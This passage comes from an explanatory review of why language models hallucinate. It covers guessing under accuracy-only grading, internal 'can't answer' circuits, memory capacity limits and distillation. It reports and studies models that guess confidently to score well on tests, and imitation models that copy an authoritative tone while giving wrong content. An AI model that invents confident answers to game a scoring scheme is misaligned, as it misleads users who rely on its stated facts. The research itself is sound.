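| Model | Accuracy, marking not stated | With the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the check |
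|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model and raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The check improved accuracy slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty, but for that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain.

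Stating the penalty improved some scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They were still guessing too often, and would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Familiar names and the "can't answer" circuit

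A model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer in order to decline at the right moments. Researchers have looked for this sign among the model's *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, such as a particular person.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to say it has too little information. The name of a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch the circuit off, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves it on, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

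The circuit can also misfire without interference if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. The familiar name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, and when the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, Claude declined to answer. Something similar may have happened with Kalai's thesis, but nobody has traced those answers.

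Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found features of this kind in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for names in one group. In the smaller Gemma, one feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

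The researchers then asked the models 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline nearly all of them. Removing that feature's influence made it decline far fewer. The pattern was the same but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already created. That fits the first half of Kalai's account, in which a base model has no reason to say "I don't know" even if it has the information needed to do so.

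The boosts Ferrando and colleagues used were about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity at that point, so their experiment shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they do in ordinary use. A model can also recognise a name without having the right answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that boosting the recognition features has its usual effect there too.

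### False answers that look like memories

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined how well such signals separate true answers from false ones. They gave Llama 3 and Mistral models 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is false, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, the answer "Portland" is closer to a blind guess.

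The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error an *associated hallucination* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller, which meant the name had mattered less. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

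Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors on the model's internal activity. The best one for Llama scored 0.93 at separating correct answers from unassociated hallucinations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 for associated hallucinations. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.86 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.49, about chance, for associated ones. They concluded that the internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

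Part of this contrast follows from the definition. Associated hallucinations are defined as errors in which the model relied on the name as heavily as in its correct answers, so the two were bound to look similar in that respect. They also looked similar in parts of the model that the researchers hadn't used for sorting, which strengthens the conclusion.

The mix of errors varies with the subject's fame. Among the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A detector that works well for unknown people may therefore miss many of the errors about well-known people.

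Training the model to decline had the same problem. After practice on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After practice on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new associated ones. These results come from two fairly small models completing short sentences, and Cheang and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model reports its own confidence.

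### Objections to the incentive account

DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays even though the question asked it to answer only if it knew and nobody was scoring its answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are always in "test-taking" mode, because years of selection by test scores have made them prone to guessing. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show it, because it compares finished models under different instructions. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once under each marking scheme, and count the invented dates.

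Developers also have reasons to discourage guessing, and they do. The makers of Gemma 2 included training examples that encourage refusals, and Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. They argue that progress is harder than it needs to be while every abstention lowers accuracy, and the results of the two-answer check support this narrower claim well.

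A model with web search can look up a birthday instead of guessing, but some birthdays aren't listed anywhere. Whenever a search fails, right-or-wrong marking still favours making up a date over admitting that the search found nothing.

Choosing the penalty is a more practical problem. Kalai and colleagues concede that users hardly ever state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to check that a patient is getting the right treatment. Stating the penalty at least makes a test fair, because every model then gets the rule for scoring mistakes before it answers.

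Better incentives also can't give a model a signal it lacks. The negative scores under penalties of 3 and 9 show that instructions alone weren't enough for late-2025 models, though training with such penalties might achieve more. If Cheang and colleagues are right, that training should work better for strangers' birthdays than for false details about famous people, where a wrong answer looks much like a recalled fact.

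## Why small models misremember facts they were trained on

A birthday can appear many times in a model's training data and the model can still get it wrong, because its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Small models can store the least. This limit helps explain why they lack so many details, but not why they output a made-up date instead of "I don't know".

### Two bits per parameter

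Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be distinguished. Identifying one year out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, and identifying one day in the same 200 years takes about 16. An exact birth date therefore needs roughly twice as much memory as the year alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can hold. Nobody knows how much knowledge real text contains, so they invented up to 20 million people and randomly picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Together with a pronoun, these details came to 47.6 bits per person. They turned the details into short biographies, worded in many different ways, and trained models from scratch on only these biographies.

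They then calculated how many bits each model had stored from its predictions. A model that gives the right university no more probability than any of the other 299 has stored nothing about it, while one that gives it a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. After enough training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The number and width of their layers made little difference. At that rate, a million of these biographies, including names, would fill a model with about 27 million parameters.

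Later estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports about 2.2 bits per parameter for its larger sets of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites 3.6 bits per parameter from a 2025 study of memorisation by Morris and colleagues.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. But this assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training, though the wording can vary. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

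Other training text also takes up a model's limited capacity. When biographies made up only an eighth of the training text and the rest was junk, models stored a twentieth as much biographical knowledge as they did without the junk, if each fact appeared 100 times. At 1,000 appearances, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of the biographies, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

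Shrinking a trained model can also make it lose knowledge. Developers often round its parameters to fewer binary digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding to 8 binary digits did almost no harm in these tests, but rounding to 4 reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Facts never seen and facts stored imprecisely

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) distinguish errors about facts absent from a model's training data from errors about facts the model was trained on but stored too imprecisely to recall. Kalai and Vempala's one-occurrence bound concerns only the first kind.

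Wang and colleagues imagine a quiz in which every question has the same set of possible answers and chance decides which one is right. No pattern connects questions with answers, so the learner has to memorise them. It must answer every question and can't look anything up. Its expected share of wrong answers, *E*, has a lower limit:

*E* ≥ (*M*/*N*) · *D* + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*K*)

- *N* is the number of possible questions.
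- *M* is the number of questions whose answers the learner saw in training.
- *K* is the number of possible answers to each question.
- *D* is the lowest possible error rate on the facts it saw. It depends on *K* and on *B*/*M*, where *B* is the memory available for answers, in bits.

The second half of the formula covers questions the learner never saw. The learner can only guess at these, so with ten possible answers it gets 90% of them wrong.

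The first half covers the facts it did see. Storing one of them exactly takes log₂ *K* bits. If *B*/*M* is at least that large, *D* is zero. If it is smaller, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives *D* through the equation

*B*/*M* = log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* · log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The two subtracted terms are the memory saved by tolerating errors. A record with errors in it doesn't have to show which answers are wrong, which saves *h*(*D*) bits per fact, or what they should have been, which saves the rest.

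Suppose each question has ten possible answers and the learner has 160 bits of memory. Storing an exact answer takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the memory can hold 160/3.32 ≈ 48 facts without loss. If the learner spreads the same memory evenly over 96 facts, each gets only 1.67 bits. At an error rate of 26%, the equation gives 3.32 − 0.83 − 0.82 = 1.67 bits. The learner therefore gets at least 25 of the 96 facts wrong, although it was trained on all of them.

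The next table extends the example to a quiz with 5,000 questions. The memory is 160 bits throughout, and the figures are the lowest errors the theory allows.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.33 | 0% | 89.1% |
| 96 | 1.67 | 26% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 83% | 83.1% |

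As the learner sees more facts, its overall error falls, even though it becomes less reliable on each fact it has seen. A model's overall accuracy could therefore improve while the model misremembers more of its training facts.

A learner that has to answer everything can get up to 71 of the 96 facts right by spreading its memory thinly across them, compared with about 53 if it stored 48 exactly and guessed the rest. Real models seem to spread their memory too. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total amount a model memorises stays constant as its training set grows beyond its capacity, and that the model divides this amount equally among the examples. Facts on the web, however, appear anywhere from once to millions of times.

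The theory understates the memory a learner needs, because the 160 bits cover only the answers. Recording which 96 of the 5,000 questions it has seen would take about 680 bits more. The theory also treats every wrong answer in the quiz as equally bad, so it understates how useful limited memory can be when an answer can be partly right, as a date can. A model with only 8 bits for a birth date could store the year exactly and reliably answer "1879", even though the day was lost.

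### Teaching random digits to Qwen and DeepSeek models

Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training models on facts that they couldn't have already learned or inferred. They made up random names and assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9. They stored these facts in *LoRA adapters*, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. An adapter's *rank* sets its size, so a rank-64 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter on the same model.

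Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The last one in the table is an older Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. The figures are error rates on facts the models saw in training, with the questions worded much as they were then.

| Model | Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
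| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 29.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 43.1% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16 | 3.5% | 5.2% | 33.4% | 84.6% |

Errors rise steeply with the number of facts, but with larger adapters the rise starts at a higher number. The DeepSeek model got 89% to 90% wrong on names it had never seen, regardless of how many facts it had to remember, as expected from guessing among ten digits. With 28,672 facts to remember, it did hardly better on names it had seen.

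Rewording the question also caused errors. With only 512 facts, the DeepSeek model got 3.5% wrong on direct questions and 15.2% wrong on paraphrased ones. The model could produce nearly all of these digits when asked directly, so limited capacity can't explain the difference.

In a further test, each fact determined the answers to ten questions, just as a birth year also determines the decade and the century. With 8,192 questions, the models got 9.1% wrong, compared with 44.7% when every question had its own independent answer. But they didn't get the full benefit of this structure. With 28,672 questions determined by only 2,868 facts, they got 56.3% wrong, a higher error than on 8,192 independent facts.

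An adapter's rank is a fair proxy for its relative capacity within one model and one training recipe. It doesn't measure the number of bits in the formula, as Wang and colleagues stress, and it is little guide to the size of a whole model. Random digits for 28,672 names take only about 95,000 bits, while even the smallest of these adapters has millions of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, none of them would have been close to full.

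Adapters seem to store facts much less efficiently than whole models. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, found that adapters on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model held about 0.27 bits per trainable parameter at rank 2 and 0.17 at rank 4. Small models they trained from scratch held about 2 bits per parameter. If those figures are typical, doubling an adapter's size from rank 2 to rank 4 increases its total memory by only about a quarter.

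Brief training probably also contributed. Wang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B each fact 20 times and the larger models 16 times, far short of Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000. The number of repetitions was the same at every load, so it can't by itself explain the rise in errors. But the experiment doesn't show whether the adapter ran out of capacity or was trained too little to tell thousands of similar facts apart.

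### Long-tail facts by model size

The classic evidence from natural text comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

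To check that the documents were responsible, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, leaving out the documents for a sample of questions the second time. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had been well documented. People who could read the relevant page did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions weren't simply harder.

Larger models were more accurate at every level of rarity. On facts with fewer than 100 documents, each doubling of the number of parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that models reliably remembered facts only about popular subjects and needed to search for information about less popular ones.

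Larger models still recall rare facts better than smaller ones. Li tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. For example, storing the year an institution was founded, if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, takes about 9 bits in any model.

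In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against publication databases. Of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 30% were fully correct, and for another 42% the checker couldn't confirm that the work existed. At 70 billion parameters the figures were 63% and 18%, and at 405 billion they were 72% and 13%. The remaining references were mostly real works with some wrong details, or cases the checker couldn't settle.

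The smallest models reused the same titles and surnames. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) with different publication years. The book is real and on the right subject, so those references would have been correct without the year. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

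Scores depended on topic as well as model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 papers in the database. The researchers extrapolated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate was much higher, at a quadrillion, but the tasks differ, and both estimates extend a trend far beyond the models tested.

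Not all of these errors come from missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it in the article. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text.

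Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23%. As storage improved, recall failures caused a growing share of the errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall roughly 26% to 34% of them. Letting the models reason before answering reduced that share to 11% or 12%.

For the leading models, rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Limited capacity is therefore a better explanation for the mistakes of a 1-billion-parameter model than for those of a leading one, at least on Wikipedia facts. Much of what Li tested is more obscure, and even the largest models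 may not have those answers stored.

### Whether small models register their own ignorance

Even small models can carry an internal sign that they lack an answer, as Ferrando and colleagues found in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

An informal experiment with two even smaller chat models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, suggests that this kind of signal can appear and then fade. The experimenter asked for the freezing point of water under normal conditions and on "Planet Xylon", which doesn't exist, and at each layer added up the probability of words such as "unknown" and "fictional". For the invented planet, this total rose sharply partway through the model and then fell before the model gave a confident answer.

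The evidence is thin. It rests on a few prompts and a hand-picked list of words, and the part of the Llama model examined most closely may respond to any unusual word. Replacing selected activity with activity from the real question lowered the total by only about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. The experiment also didn't include larger models, so it can't show that small ones are worse at using the signal.

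A model's ignorance of an invented planet is easier to detect than its imprecise memory of a real person's birthday. The model has seen the person's name in training, so a signal for unfamiliar names may not activate. Cheang and colleagues' findings on associated hallucinations suggest the same difficulty, since the model's internal states during these errors resemble those during correct recall.

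### The same memory with and without "I don't know"

Most of these experiments gave models little room to abstain. Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a digit as wrong. Smith and colleagues asked for ten references and no commentary, and only one model refused a topic. Li gave no credit for declining to answer. Their results show that smaller models recall fewer facts, but not whether they guess more often when they can't recall the answer.

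The example with 160 bits and 96 facts shows how much the results depend on the option to decline. The table compares three ways of using the memory under Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme. The last row assumes the best result the theory allows.

| Use of the 160 bits | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store 48 facts exactly, guess the rest | 53 | 43 | 0 | 53 | 10 | −77 |
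| Store 48 facts exactly, decline the rest | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Store all 96 imprecisely, always answer | 71 | 25 | 0 | 71 | 46 | −4 |

Every row uses the same amount of memory, but the number of false answers ranges from 0 to 43. Without a penalty for false answers, storing every fact imprecisely scores best by a wide margin. With a penalty of 1, it scores slightly lower than storing half the facts exactly and declining to answer about the rest.

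Guo and Li make the strongest case that limited memory itself favours hallucination. Their hypothetical model scores every plausible claim, such as "this person was born on March 10", by how likely it is to be true. Almost all such claims are false. They proved that when memory is limited, the model minimises the usual training error by giving all the true claims the same high score and giving some false claims that score too, so no cut-off can remove those false claims without removing the true ones.

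With *b* bits per fact, the share of false claims that get the high score is 1/2^*b*. At 5 bits per birthday, that is 1 in 32, so about 11 of the 364 wrong dates would score as high as the right one. Guo and Li found the predicted overlap in tiny networks trained on random strings of letters, and in a Qwen model trained on random 13-digit numbers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. These models judged claims instead of writing answers, so the results apply only indirectly to a chatbot that makes up a date.

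Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a related limit that also applies when a model rejects some true claims. If it accepts a share *a* of them, the share *f* of false claims that it also accepts satisfies

*f* ≥ 1 / 2^((*b* + *h*(*a*)) / *a*)

where *h* is the same function as before. With 5 bits per birthday and every true date accepted, *f* is at least 1 in 32. If the model may reject half of the true dates, the limit drops to 1 in 4,096, or less than one wrong date for every ten people. Reaching it would mean using the memory differently from the start, by storing fewer birthdays more precisely. Guo and Li accordingly suggest putting more weight on rejecting false claims during training. In their experiments, pushing a model harder to recognise every true fact made it accept many more false ones.

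## What distilled models copy from their teachers

In distillation, a *student* model learns from a stronger *teacher* model. A large teacher can give exact dates that a small student has never stored. Training on those dates could fill gaps in the student's knowledge, or it could teach the student to state dates whether or not it has stored them.

### ChatGPT's style without its facts

In early 2023, many developers hoped that small open models could catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained three models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million *tokens* (words or word fragments) of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online.

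About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. The models did much worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives scores for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Extra training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
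|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98% after the largest amount of training, the same share as for ChatGPT. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

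Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the scores were lower because the chatty training text didn't match a test that expects a few words, so the scores don't prove that the conversations destroyed knowledge. The gain from the 6,000 short questions probably came from the models getting better at giving facts they already had, since so few answers can't cover much of Wikipedia. The researchers saw *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) mainly as a way to draw out existing knowledge. They warned that imitating a better model could therefore train a student to guess.

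### A teacher's text and a teacher's probabilities

Gudibande and colleagues had only ChatGPT's text. Developers with full access to a teacher can also use the probability it gives to every possible next token. A common method combines the two by minimising

loss = (1 − α) · *L*(text) + α · *L*(teacher)

- *L*(text) is large when the student gives a low probability to the token that comes next in the text.
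- *L*(teacher) is large when the student's probabilities are far from the teacher's.
- α sets the teacher's influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

A single answer from the teacher omits information that the teacher's probabilities contain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, each stated as definitely as a correct date would be. If the training set contains only one of them, it doesn't show the student that the teacher was uncertain. The teacher's probabilities would presumably be spread over several months, so a student trained on them could learn the uncertainty too. It still wouldn't learn to say "I don't know" unless the teacher gave that answer some probability.

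Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied this loss of doubt on biomedical questions with two very small models, GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2 as the student. Students trained on one random teacher answer per question varied less in their answers than the teacher did. In another experiment, where all the students were trained on the same teacher answers, they varied slightly more than the teacher, so distillation doesn't always reduce variation.

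Using five teacher answers per question instead of one raised the students' similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353, where 1 is a perfect match. Two refinements, which average the answers or weight them by how much they vary, raised it to 0.365. Cui and Pei present this as a reduction in hallucination, but their measure compares the overall meaning of answers, so a wrong day in a date would probably barely change the score.

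### Learning the shape of an answer

Suppose a teacher model can give Mohammed Racim's birthday, June 24, 1896, and its student can't. The training example rewards the student for giving that date and doesn't train it to answer "I don't know." The student could memorise the date, but that takes repetition and helps with only one question. Learning to answer birthday questions with a day, a month and a year lowers the error on all of them.

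Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe what a model learns in this situation as an intelligent "blind guess". It is the one distribution of answers, *P*, that gives the lowest total error over all the unfamiliar training questions:

*P* = the distribution that minimises Σ loss(*P*, *sᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is the target answer to question *i*. In ordinary fine-tuning, *P* is simply the mix of target answers. If 1,000 unfamiliar birthday questions all have exact dates as targets, the blind guess is always a date. If 300 of the targets are "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know" 30% of the time.

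One experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to choosing B half the time and C the other half.

Another experiment used TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly declined to answer instead. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, declined as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

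That last result matters for distillation because a teacher's refusals reflect the limits of its own knowledge. The student will lack some of the same facts, since obscure facts are hard for both. But on questions that only the teacher can answer, the student is trained only on confident answers.

Kang and colleagues also trained models with rewards instead of examples. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, which made answering worthwhile only above a 60% chance of being right, they declined. Only the reward for abstaining changed, so this comes close to the direct test missing from Kalai and colleagues' comparison of finished models. It supports their claim that marking schemes can train models to guess, at least on quiz and multiple-choice questions.

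### Training on facts the model lacks

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of unknown facts in fine-tuning. Its training answers came from a database rather than a teacher model, but the same problem arises in distillation whenever the teacher has learned facts that the student hasn't.

To find out what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, the team asked it each question 170 times, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never got it right, as happened with 36% of them. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

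The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on new questions, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. The damage came with longer training. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · *k* − 8.3 · *u*

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. It did fall by that much, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

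In the most extreme case, the team trained the model for 50 passes on unknown facts only. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" worked much better. The table shows results per 100 test questions, converted from the published percentages, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

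| Target for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped at the best point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the best point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

When training was stopped at the best point, the model trained to decline gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Its hallucination rate, by AA-Omniscience's definition, fell from 100% to 35%. The model had the same knowledge before fine-tuning in every row, so most of the difference came from how it had learned to respond when it didn't know the answer.

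Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, because determining which facts it had learned required more than 15 million answers. They note that Meta's Llama 3 team also kept its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Damage to similar facts

A habit of guessing explains why a model invents answers to unfamiliar questions, but it explains less well why a model would lose facts it had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute that loss to interference between facts about similar names.

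In one study, researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known well before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't drop when the unknown facts were left out of training.

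The next experiment taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two more sets of names fell in between. After training on 10,000 new facts, the model lost more knowledge about real places when the new names were more similar to the names of real cities, as measured inside the model before fine-tuning.

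| New names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed names, two parts replaced with random characters | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed names, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for mixed names and at most 4 for random labels. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases, so a general shortage of storage can't explain the difference.

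The explanation treats the model as a memory in which similar names have overlapping addresses. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The total disturbance to a stored fact grows roughly as

η · √(*M* · *r*² / *d*)

where η is the size of each training step, *M* is the number of new facts, *r*² is their average squared overlap with the stored name, and *d* is the number of dimensions in which the model represents names. At the same overlap, a hundred times as many new facts cause ten times the disturbance. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead that the right answer had over its nearest rival. The formula is only an approximation, but it predicts the order of the rows in the table correctly.

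The remedy is a form of distillation in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. Kaplan and colleagues saved the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised it for moving away from the saved copy's probabilities as it learned the new ones. This *self-distillation* reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected old knowledge, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

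The researchers repeated the test with Alpaca, one of the data sets that Gudibande and colleagues list as imitating OpenAI's models. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. Fine-tuning on imitation data can therefore cause some loss of knowledge, but the loss here was small, and self-distillation avoided it.

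These results count against the guessing habit as the main cause of forgetting, since the model practised answering just as much with random labels. They don't show whether the habit causes invented answers to unfamiliar questions, because the model had been able to answer all the test questions, so a greater readiness to answer couldn't have hurt its performance. Kang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on whether the habit causes invented answers.

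### Distillation midway through training

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of students trained with and without a teacher. *Mid-training* is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller collection of high-quality text. The student was an open OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The team trained copies of it on the same 60 billion further tokens, some from the text alone and others also from the probabilities of a larger teacher.

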